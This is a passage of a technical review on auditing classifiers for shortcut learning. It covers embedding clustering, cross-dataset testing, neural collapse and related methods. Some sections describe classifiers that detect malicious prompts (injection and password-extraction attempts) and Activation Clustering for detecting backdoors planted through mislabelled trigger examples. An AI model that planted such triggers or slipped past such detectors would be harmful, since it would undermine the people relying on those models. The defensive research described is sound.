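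|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 25 reviews) | 77.3% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.3% (about 75 reviews) | 77.0% | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% (about 250 reviews) | 77.4% | 76.8% | 3.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews barely changes from row to row. But at a share of 1%, the networks misclassified nearly every negative review that mentioned the good actor. A test set split from the altered collection would hardly have revealed this problem, because the planted names would appear in about 2% of its reviews. Classifying all of those correctly instead of 77% would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

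The average makes the effect at 0.1% look more certain than it is. Inserting Morgan Freeman's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.6% to 53.7%, and Cate Blanchett's lowered it from 86.7% to 71.8%. Inserting Tom Hanks's or Meryl Streep's name changed it by less than one percentage point. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only one network per pair at each share, so these differences could come from the names or from chance.

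They also varied how consistently each name appeared with one class. When each actor appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, and only 80% of those reviews were in the expected class, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews where the sentiment didn't match the name's expected class. A shortcut can therefore lower accuracy even if it is both rare and unreliable.

Although the test score hardly moved, the shortcut was detectable inside the networks. At a share of 0.3%, a few components near the output gave planted names more weight than random ones. Switching these components off reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than one point. At lower shares, the most important component no longer responded differently to planted and random names. Eshuijs and colleagues did not cluster the embeddings. A cluster audit of their data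 would have had to find a group of about 75 reviews among almost 25,000.

### Holding out a whole dataset

If a shortcut is specific to one source of data, testing the classifier on a source it has never seen can reveal the shortcut. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers of malicious prompts this way. Malicious prompts are messages that try to make a language model break its rules, including instructions hidden in an email or document that the model has to read.

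Fomin combined 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After two similar datasets were merged, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. One of the benign datasets consisted of emails from Enron. For prompts from these eleven datasets, anything that identifies the source also identifies the class.

To build the main classifier, Fomin ran every prompt through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and saved the output of its last layer at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trained a logistic regression on these outputs to separate malicious from benign prompts. The outputs play the same role as a penultimate-layer embedding.

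The classifier's AUC was 0.997 on ordinary test data. Fomin then ran leave-one-dataset-out testing, training the classifier on all datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The AUC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912. With three other language models, the gap between ordinary cross-validation (testing on rotating portions of the same data) and leave-one-dataset-out testing was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

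Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others when the classifier had not trained on any of their data. On one collection of mixed prompts, called jayavibhav, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on another, called safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a substantial share of both classes.

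However, shortcuts are only one possible cause of the gap. Holding out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack from the training data. Nearly all the prompts that try to extract a secret password came from the Mosscap dataset, so a classifier trained without it had few examples of that attack. Its accuracy on Mosscap was 79.4%, compared with 99.5% in the ordinary test, and some of that drop may come from the new task rather than a lost shortcut. The overall AUC also combines scores from separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best cut-off between benign and malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

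Fomin also mapped the embeddings in two dimensions and found that the prompts formed distinct clusters by dataset. A separate logistic regression correctly identified a prompt's dataset from its embedding 89% of the time. Information about the dataset was therefore available to the malicious-prompt classifier, but these results don't show that the classifier used it, because the language model had produced the embeddings before anyone trained a classifier on them.

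To find out which features depended on a single dataset, Fomin needed features that people could interpret. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, rewrote each embedding from an earlier layer as a list of 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active for a typical prompt. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as role-play or text in a foreign language. A logistic regression on them gives each feature j a weight w(j). Fomin retrained it without each dataset i in turn and calculated

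retention(j) = the smallest value, over all i, of w(j) without dataset i / w(j) with all datasets

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4 when all the datasets are present. If the weight stays above 3.6 whichever dataset is left out, the feature's retention is at least 0.9. If the weight drops to 0.4 without the Enron emails, the retention is 0.1, so nearly all the feature's value as a clue came from that dataset. A negative retention means that the feature counts as evidence for the opposite class once a dataset is left out.

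Fomin flagged features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) fell below this threshold. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the share would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked like signs of an attack to someone who only compared the classes. A cluster audit has the same weakness if the auditor only checks whether clusters are pure.

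A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attempts to steal passwords, a feature that detects such attempts will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap accounted for six of the flagged features, more than any other dataset. Removing all the flagged features lowered the average AUC by 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the flagged features caused the gap.

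### Four ways to check a classifier

The table compares ordinary testing, testing on another source, worst-group accuracy and the cluster audit. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and shortcut. The last column shows how each check applies to the two imaginary models, assuming the second source contains similar files without the naming pattern.

| Check | What it needs | What it answers | What it misses | Models A and B |
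|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test accuracy | Labelled examples held out from the collection | How often is the classifier right on data like the data collected? | Shortcuts that run through the collection | 95% and 97.5% |
| Test on another source | Labelled examples collected elsewhere | Does the performance carry over to that source? | Shortcuts that both sources share, and the reason for any drop | 95% and 50% |
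| Worst-group accuracy | Examples labelled by class and shortcut, including counterexamples | How well does the classifier do when a known shortcut misleads it? | Shortcuts that nobody has labelled | 95% and 0% |
| Cluster audit | The network, its training data and someone to read the clusters | What do examples with similar embeddings have in common? | The error rate, and shortcuts without a visible cluster | 475 and 0 of the 500 exceptions are with the malware |

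Only the first three checks measure how often a classifier is right. A cluster audit can't replace them, because a mediocre classifier can have tidy clusters that show no sign of a shortcut. Ordinary accuracy also takes little work to measure, and it is the right measure for a classifier that will only be used on data like its test set.

Testing on images from a second source also doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut in advance. The pneumonia network's AUC would have fallen at the Indiana hospital even if nobody had noticed the metal tokens. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, a network trained on one large collection of chest X-rays reached an AUC of 0.85 on test images from that collection but 0.73 on images from another.

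Verma's news classifiers show that a second test can also reverse a ranking. On a random split, the language model DistilBERT beat a simple word-based classifier, with an F1 score of 0.999 against 0.991. Verma then trained both on some topics and tested them on others. DistilBERT's average precision (roughly the area under the precision-recall curve) fell to 0.871, while the simpler classifier's fell only to 0.948. Anyone choosing by ordinary test scores would have picked the wrong model for new topics, much as they would pick B over A. Similarly, Suhail and Sethi's three network designs had almost the same accuracy on images with the white square, but the vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) lost the most accuracy without it.

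The second source has to differ in whatever the shortcut relies on, though. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, average precision hardly changed, because the outlets had kept their house styles. Likewise, the file-name classifier's newer test files would not have revealed a naming habit that lasted through 2017. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that one satellite-image benchmark uses test pictures several years newer than the training pictures, but they don't reverse the misleading correlations. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that outside data can contain the same shortcut as the original data, so a good external result may not be enough to rule it out.

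A network can do clearly worse on images from one outside source but not on images from another. Zech and colleagues trained a network only on NIH images. Its AUC was 0.750 on NIH images, 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai and 0.725 on images from Indiana. The drop at Mount Sinai was clear, but the one at Indiana could have been due to chance. Some recent classifiers lose very little on outside data. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports drops of 0.9 to 2.7 points for five networks tested on two outside collections of X-rays.

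A large drop can be hard to interpret too. In Verma's test on new topics, the word-based classifier's F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.807. But F1 depends on the share of fake articles, which was 12% in that test set and 46% in the random one. When Verma resampled to restore the original share, the score was 0.943, so most of the drop came from the change in proportions. Proportions can differ even more than this. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) compares collections of facial expressions, and one facial movement is present in 65% of one collection and 1% of another. Verma's classifiers did little better than guessing on a third dataset, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, but that dataset consists of political statements averaging 18 words, while the training articles averaged more than 400.

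Worst-group accuracy is easier to interpret because it isolates one shortcut. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, contains bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On the version where the background matches 95% of the time, ordinary training gives an average accuracy of 90.7% but only 64.9% for the worst group, according to *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025).

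The groups are hard to get because somebody has to know the shortcut, label it in every test example and find enough counterexamples. Delzer and Bender made their validation sets realistic, with 200 images and only two in each of the smallest groups. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to choose between models. Even methods that train without group labels often depend on them later. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to select the final model for every method it compared.

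Researchers can sometimes find the counterexamples to a shortcut without labels. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied the same small disturbance to every training image and recorded which predictions changed. Predictions changed far more often for images that didn't fit the shortcut, probably because the network had memorised them individually. Giving these images more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. But this method finds only the images that don't fit the shortcut, and someone still has to work out what the shortcut is.

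A cluster audit can help detect shortcuts without a second source of data or existing group labels. If an auditor notices a mark shared by the examples in a cluster, they can label the examples that have it and then calculate worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain group labels in a similar way, but instead of embeddings they clustered maps of how much each part of the network's input or internal features had contributed to its decisions. On some datasets they found usable clusters only after a lot of tuning, even though they already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found them.

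## Theory: when a shortcut forms its own cluster and when it does not

A shortcut need not form its own cluster, so it is unsurprising that Delzer and Bender had trouble finding usable clusters. Whether one forms depends on how far the shortcut moves the embeddings compared with other variation, and on how many members of the class have the shortcut.

### A toy model

Suppose the embedding of an example from class c is

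z = m(c) + s · b + noise

Here m(c) is the part that all members of class c share. The number s is 1 if the example has the mark and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the shift that the mark causes. The noise is everything else that differs between examples and has standard deviation σ in every direction.

If half of the malicious files have random-looking names, then along the direction of b the unmarked files scatter around one point and the marked files around another, a distance |b| away. When |b| equals σ, the combined distribution has a single peak, and even an auditor who knew the right direction and cut halfway between the groups would put 31% of the files on the wrong side. Two peaks appear once |b| exceeds 2σ. The error is 16% at 2σ and 2% at 4σ.

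But the auditor doesn't know the direction. Clustering algorithms generally use distances across all the dimensions, and the noise from each dimension adds up. In D dimensions, the typical distance is √(2Dσ²) between two files of the same group and √(2Dσ² + |b|²) between files of different groups. With 1,024 dimensions and |b| = 4σ, these distances are 45.3σ and 45.4σ. So two groups that barely overlap along the direction of b can have a silhouette score close to 0. Real noise is rarely spread this evenly across dimensions, but the calculation shows why it can help to compress the embeddings first, as Kuhn and colleagues did, as long as the compression keeps the direction of b.

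Now let a share p of the malicious files have the mark. The variance of the class along b is

σ² + p(1 − p)|b|²

The second term is the mark's contribution. It is |b|²/4 when half the files in the class have the mark, about |b|²/100 when 99% do, and zero when all of them do. When every file has the mark, they all move by the same amount, so the mark creates no gap inside the class and only moves the whole class away from the other one. If no benign file has the mark, the gap between the class averages is then m(malicious) − m(benign) + b.

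The auditor then sees one pure, well-separated cluster per class, which an excellent classifier might also produce. The auditor can observe only the sum m(malicious) + b in the embeddings, so no clustering algorithm can determine how much of the gap between the clusters comes from the mark.

### Shortcut or subtype?

The same equation also applies when there is no shortcut. Let s be 1 for files from one malware family and 0 for the rest, and let b be the shift caused by that family's code. The family forms a pure cluster, just as the files with random names did.

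Networks do produce such clusters without any shortcut. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs. Airplanes and dogs, for example, got the same label. The trained network still kept airplanes and dogs apart in its embeddings, although nothing in the labels rewarded it for doing so. (GEORGE, a method for making networks less dependent on shortcuts, assumes that subclasses generally form separate groups in this way.)

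Benign files can help show whether a malicious cluster reflects random file names or a malware family. Some benign files may also have random names, but a malware family has no benign members. If the benign files with random names sit close to the malicious cluster, the network is probably responding to names. This evidence isn't conclusive, because genuine warning signs also appear in benign files.

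### Easy features come first

Training affects the size of b. Networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones (simplicity bias), so a simple mark can produce a large shift before the network has learned much about the task.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Every input in their model is a list of +1s and −1s, and its class depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry alone predicts the class, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which agrees with the class most of the time.

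A network with one hidden layer learns the third entry first, and its weight on that entry grows exponentially. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence, so they contribute little to the error, and further training does little to teach it the real rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

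The proof requires the share of exceptions to approach zero as the inputs get longer. When that share stays constant, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the real rule too. It keeps the shortcut and splits into separate groups of units for the two features.

### SPARE: clustering early in training

If a classifier learns the shortcut first, the best time to look for it may be near the start of training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) based a method called SPARE on this idea in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*.

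Their theory covers a network with one hidden layer and two classes. Each input is the sum of a core feature v(c), which really belongs to the class, a spurious feature v(s) and some noise. With enough data and enough hidden units, such a network behaves almost like a linear model at first. Its output then grows in proportion to the number of training steps, and the contributions of the two features are proportional to

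core: |v(c)|² × (size of the class) / n

spurious: |v(s)|² × (number with the feature in this class − number in the other class) / n

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose there are 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. Random names occur in 9,500 of the malicious files and 500 of the benign ones, and all other files have ordinary names. If both features have length 1, the core feature contributes 0.5 and a random name contributes 0.45. If the name feature is twice as long, its contribution quadruples to 1.8. Malicious files with random names then get an output of 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. Malicious files with ordinary names get 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, which is on the benign side of zero. The gap between these groups widens with every step, so a clustering algorithm can separate them unless the noise is too large.

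This phase ends when the near-linear model has learned all it can. What matters from then on is each feature's noise-to-signal ratio R, meaning how much the feature varies between examples divided by its strength. A white square that looks the same in every picture has a very low ratio, while a disease that looks different in every patient has a high one. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues prove that, for examples that fit the shortcut, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most about

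√2 × R(spurious) / R(core)

With labels of +1 and −1, the bound is 0.14 if the shortcut's ratio is 0.1 and the core feature's is 1. The output therefore depends almost entirely on the shortcut, even though the core feature predicts the class more reliably. The result assumes that the classes are the same size and that exceptions are rare.

SPARE trains a network for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then clusters its outputs within each class. In the toy model, working on one class at a time removes m(c), which would otherwise dominate the clustering. The silhouette score determines the number of clusters. SPARE then trains the network while drawing examples from small clusters more often. With full balancing, each example in a cluster of 500 would be drawn 19 times as often as each example in a cluster of 9,500.

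The table shows worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent. GEORGE clusters the embeddings after training has finished.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | GEORGE | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 0.0 | 76.4 | 83.0 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 62.6 | 76.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photos of celebrities) | Gender | 47.7 | 54.9 | 90.3 |
| UrbanCars | Background and a nearby object | 28.4 | 35.2 | 76.9 |

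Some of SPARE's lead comes from how it retrains the network. To isolate the effect of the groups, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also used SPARE's groups with GroupDRO, the training method that GEORGE uses. GroupDRO concentrates on the worst-performing group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.6%, still 11.4 points above GEORGE. This is fairly good evidence for clustering early, but SPARE also clusters outputs instead of embeddings, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also used group labels on validation data to choose the epoch for clustering, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut couldn't do.

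Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, was a more realistic test because it had no known shortcut and no group labels. The researchers looked at the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, starting with those whose images the network misclassified most often. The network was mistaking many frogs for insects. At epoch 8, the insect class divided into two clusters, one of which was visibly associated with green leaves. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network showed that it still relied on leaves at the end of training.

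The researchers then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had correctly identified 92.8% of the exceptions, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE. Retraining raised accuracy on the frog exceptions from 80.8% to 92.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. The improvement for frogs may be less impressive than it looks, because all the accuracies reported for this group are consistent with it having 26 test images, which would make the gain three images.

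### Neural collapse

Clustering at the end of training has another possible problem. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network already classifies essentially all its training examples correctly. They trained 480 networks of three common designs on seven image datasets, mostly for 350 epochs, and found four changes that tend to occur together:

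- The embeddings of each class shrink towards their average.
- The class averages become equally long and equally far apart. With three classes, for example, they form an equilateral triangle.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest average.

They named this neural collapse. The shrinkage is the part that threatens an audit. A common measure of it is

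NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where Σ_W describes the variation within classes, Σ_B⁺ is a form of inverse of the variation between class averages, and C is the number of classes. Collapse means that NC1 approaches 0.

After a complete collapse, every malicious file would have the same embedding, whatever its name. Homogeneity would be close to 1 for any network, with or without a shortcut, so a high score would not help the auditor detect one. Even relationships between classes would disappear, because the classes' average embeddings would all be equally far apart.

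In practice, collapse is gradual, and the toy model suggests that it need not destroy the clusters. Whether they are separable within a class depends on |b| relative to σ. If training shrinks both a hundredfold, a gap of 4σ remains 4σ, and an auditor who examines that class separately can still find it.

The CIFAR-10 experiment supports this. By the standard measures, the embeddings had collapsed into five groups, one for each merged label. But Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found two smaller clusters inside each group, which matched the original classes. They used these clusters to reconstruct ten labels, then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings with those labels. It was more than 93% accurate on the original ten-class test set, about as good as a network trained on the true labels. In the merged class for which they show a map, the two clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

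This case was favourable because the merged classes were equally large and looked very different, and the researchers knew to look for two clusters in each combined class. A naming habit that occurs in 3% of a class might not remain as distinct. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues also cite mixed findings about collapse in their 2025 paper on retraining. Xu and colleagues found that collapse produces less biased representations, but Lu and colleagues found that it makes groups harder to separate.

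It's also unclear how often ordinary training gets that far. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured NC1 on four shortcut benchmarks, two with images and two with text. They had expected collapse to explain why retraining only the final layer can reduce dependence on shortcuts. NC1 fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off without approaching 0, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

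This result is less reassuring for audits because auditors usually cluster a much shorter embedding than Hill and colleagues used. Theirs had between 98,304 and 168,960 numbers per example, apparently because they took the network's outputs before averaging them over the positions in an image or text. Averaging removes some of the variation within a class, so the averaged embedding that auditors use could be closer to collapse.

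### Which layer and stage to cluster

The number of epochs is a poor guide to how far collapse has gone. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that in a three-layer network the variation within classes must be small when both the training error and its gradient (how much the error would change if the weights moved slightly) are small. An auditor can therefore treat a training error very close to zero as a warning. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before training accuracy is perfect, so an auditor who waits until then would miss the start of the process.

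It seems sensible to save the network several times during training and cluster its representations each time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ten original classes appeared in the embeddings first, and the structure imposed by the labels dominated later. SPARE likewise found its clusters within one or two epochs in pretrained networks, and at epoch 8 in the network trained from scratch. A cluster from an early version shows what the network learned first, so the auditor still has to check whether the finished network depends on it.

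Another option is to cluster representations from earlier layers. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that collapse also occurs in intermediate layers but is weaker there. However, those layers are further from the decision and may encode many features that the final layer does not use. Clustering held-out examples can also help. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network whose training embeddings collapsed while its test embeddings did not, although other researchers have found collapse on test data too.

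The file-name classifier clearly kept some structure, because HDBSCAN found 9,051 clusters in a problem with only two classes. But Nguyen and colleagues clustered both classes together, so the difference between the classes could have hidden other patterns. Repeating the analysis within each class, and on names from the test set, would have been a simple way to look for them.

### When every member of a class has the shortcut

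None of these precautions helps if every member of a class has the mark, because there are then no unmarked members to separate, even in an early version of the network or an earlier layer. The auditor needs information from outside the embeddings. Researchers have tried using how hard the task ought to be, how the network represents a suspected concept, and how it classifies examples that the training data lacks.

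#### Prediction depth

A network that can solve a difficult task in its first few layers may be using a shortcut. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured this with prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to classify an example. At each layer, they took the training examples whose embeddings were most similar to that of the example and let them vote on its class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the vote no longer changes.

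The first test used Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. A white patch was added to every training image at a position that depended on the class, without exception. The network trained on these images had an average prediction depth of 1.1, compared with 5.3 for a network trained on the original images. It classified only about 8% of the original images correctly, which is no better than guessing, while the other network classified about 98% correctly.

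Murali and colleagues also found that a perfect shortcut does little damage if it is harder to learn than the task. Their task was to tell coats from dresses, and it had an average depth of 3.9 on its own. They trained networks on stacked pairs of pictures, with the coat or dress at the bottom and a shortcut picture on top that matched the label just as reliably. Then they blanked out the top picture in the test images.

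When the top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1 (depth 2.2), accuracy without it was 51%, so the networks had ignored the clothes. When it was an airplane or a car (depth 6.8), accuracy without it was 99%. The rule was less clear when both features were easy. With the white-patch images (depth 1.1) above handwritten digits (depth 2.2), accuracy without the top picture averaged 69% and varied a lot between runs.

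On real chest X-rays, the method's warning was useful but less clear. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect a collapsed lung on images in which many patients had chest drains. Many predictions settled at layer 4 or layer 40, and these peaks were already visible after the first epoch. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant objects. The average depth was 53 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 75 when none did. The AUC was 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without.

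A low prediction depth is suspicious only if the task should be hard. Radiologists find collapsed lungs difficult to spot, so a prediction depth of 4 on that task deserves a closer look. But plain handwritten digits also have a low depth, and nobody knows how many layers it should take to recognise a malicious file name. The measure also doesn't identify the shortcut, so the researchers needed heat maps to find it.

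#### Reading the final layer's weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, by Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, introduces BEE, a method that names the shortcuts it finds. BEE relies on models such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same embedding space, so that a photograph of a dog is near the words "a dog".

BEE adds a final layer to such a model and sets each class's starting weights to the embedding of the class's name. Training then moves the weights. If nearly every picture of a fire truck also contains firefighters, the weights for "fire truck" can drift towards "firemen". To find such drift, BEE generates captions for the training images and extracts short phrases from them. A language model and a dictionary database remove phrases that refer to the classes themselves. BEE scores each remaining phrase for class k as

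score = w(k) · e − the smallest w(j) · e over all classes j

where w(k) is the list of trained weights for class k and e is the phrase's embedding. A high score means that the phrase fits class k much better than it fits some other class. None of this requires an image in which the shortcut and the label disagree.

Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested some of the phrases on generated pictures. They made 1,000 pictures for each prompt and checked them by hand.

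| Animal in the picture | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Classified as the suspected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

None of the pictures contained the suspected class. The result for firemen is striking because nearly all the errors went to fire trucks, as BEE had predicted. With shrimp, more than half of the pictures were classified as neither the correct class nor the suspected one, so part of the drop may come from a more crowded scene.

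BEE's score is computed from the final weights without subtracting the starting ones. "Firemen" is probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP before any training, so a high score doesn't prove that the network learned this connection from ImageNet. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two sources is an open problem. They argue that the data is the main source, because networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP also did worse on the altered pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1%, and the newer Swin-B's fell to 81.5%.

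They also tested the hard case by removing every exception from three training sets. GroupDRO did not help because there were no smaller groups left to concentrate on. They then penalised the final layer for placing BEE's phrases closer to one class than to another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9% on Waterbirds and from 18.6% to 31.3% on a set of online comments labelled as offensive or not, but only from 9.6% to 10.4% on CelebA. Random unrelated phrases gave 46.6% on Waterbirds, so most of the gain there came from BEE's choice of phrases.

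The main obstacle to auditing file names with BEE is that it can only find shortcuts that appear as phrases in its list and that the model's text embeddings represent well. "Firemen" meets both conditions, but "seven random consonants followed by .exe" probably doesn't.

#### Testing the missing combinations

The most direct approach is to create examples that the training data lacks. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained classifiers on text in which two features always occurred together, then tested them on the mismatched combinations. For example, one class might be code with Spanish text and the other English prose. A classifier that has learned to distinguish the languages will put Spanish prose in the first class, while one that has learned to recognise code will put it in the second.

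The researchers compared 37 features in 663 possible pairs, training with each pair matched both ways round. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by continuing to train all its weights. They also trained probes, which are linear classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, without changing the model.

A single number per feature, its strength, predicted most of the results. The difference between two features' strengths estimates how firmly the classifier will follow one over the other, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. Strengths calculated without a particular pair still predicted which of its two features the classifier would follow 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The strongest features included the text's language and whether digits replaced letters, while the weakest included whether the passage contained lies.

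The toy model explains why this works for probes. Let a be the shift caused by Spanish and b the shift caused by code. The averages of the two training classes differ by a + b, and a simple probe points roughly in that direction. Relative to the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2, so its score is

(a − b)/2 · (a + b) = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

If |a| is 4 and |b| is 3, the score is 3.5, and the probe puts Spanish prose in the Spanish class. The feature with the longer shift determines the class, even though both features predicted the training labels perfectly.

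Fine-tuning followed this rule less closely. The rank correlation between a feature's shift and its strength (1 would mean both put the features in the same order) was 0.63 when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole passage, and 0.85 when they used the position where the model was about to answer. Embeddings from that position are therefore probably better for auditing a language model than an average over the text.

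These results are tentative because an AI system did most of the work and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They estimated around an 80% chance that the overall story is right, but thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

The design also requires someone to name both features in advance, so it can only test for shortcuts that are already suspected. Once a shortcut is suspected, adding a few examples can help a lot. The researchers found that the number of counterexamples in the training data mattered more than their share of it. In another test, they added one of the two mismatched combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the other combination correctly in 69% of the pairs. It consistently failed when the gap in strength between the features was above about 12.7 on the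 log-odds scale, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1.

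## Controlled experiments: shortcuts whose location is known

When a cluster audit of an ordinary dataset finds no shortcuts, there is usually no way to tell whether the data has none or the audit missed one. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves or by using a dataset in which someone has already labelled one. They then know which examples contain the shortcut and can count how many of them fall in the same cluster.

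### Activation Clustering

Some early work of this kind came from computer security. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried to find backdoors, which attackers create by slipping examples with a secret mark and a wrong label into the training data. In one experiment, they added a sticker like a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs and labeled those pictures "speed limit". A network trained on such data classifies ordinary signs correctly, so it does well on a normal test set, but it mistakes stop signs with the sticker for speed limit signs. The sticker is a planted shortcut, because it predicts a label in the training data but has nothing to do with speed limits.

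Activation Clustering starts like the cluster audit described earlier, with a network trained on the suspect data and the penultimate-layer embeddings of that data. The remaining steps are:

1. Split the embeddings by class.
2. Compress each embedding to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions in which the data vary independently of each other. (Chen and colleagues got much the same results with 6 and 14 numbers.)
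3. Run k-means with k = 2 on each class.
4. Decide whether one of the two clusters is suspicious.

The last step matters because k-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has tampered with the class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge them:

- Remove one cluster, train a new network on the remaining data, and let it classify the removed examples. If the cluster is legitimate, the new network should mostly agree with the labels. If the cluster consists of marked examples, the new network has never seen the mark and should mostly assign them to the class they really came from.
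- Compare the sizes of the clusters. A class without marked examples should split roughly in half, while marked examples should form a small cluster of their own.
- Calculate the silhouette score, which should be higher if the class really consists of two separate groups.

The table compares these checks on four of the ten classes they examined, with and without marked examples.

| Class | Share marked | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Removed examples that kept their label |
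|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 15% | 0.21 | 1% |
| Digit 0 | None | 47% | 0.08 | 96% |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 15% | 0.22 | 0% |
| Digit 4 | None | 30% | 0.09 | 86% |
| Warning signs | 30% | 29% | 0.09 | 1% |
| Warning signs | None | 45% | 0.09 | 100% |
| Negative film reviews | 9% | 9% | 0.30 | 5% |
| Negative film reviews | None | 44% | 0.07 | 100% |

Retraining worked best. Across all ten classes, the new network agreed with the labels of at most 5% of the removed examples when the class contained marked ones, and at least 57% when it didn't. Cluster size was less reliable. The digit 4 split 30 to 70 with nothing planted in it, almost exactly as the warning signs did when 30% of them were marked. Chen and colleagues report that silhouette scores were consistently higher for classes with marked examples, but the scores for warning signs with and without marked examples are the same to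 two decimal places.

Chen and colleagues took positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end, and labelled them negative. Clustering then split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, separating the marked reviews from the others perfectly. The researchers summarised each cluster with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The main words in the large cluster included "bad", "dull" and "never", while those in the small one included "good", "fun" and "travelerthehors" (the software trims word endings). An auditor who then read a few reviews from the small cluster would notice that they were positive reviews labelled negative.

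A word list was enough here because the mark was a single word that ordinary reviews never contain. It would be much less useful for a pattern such as "random letters before .exe", where every file name has different letters.

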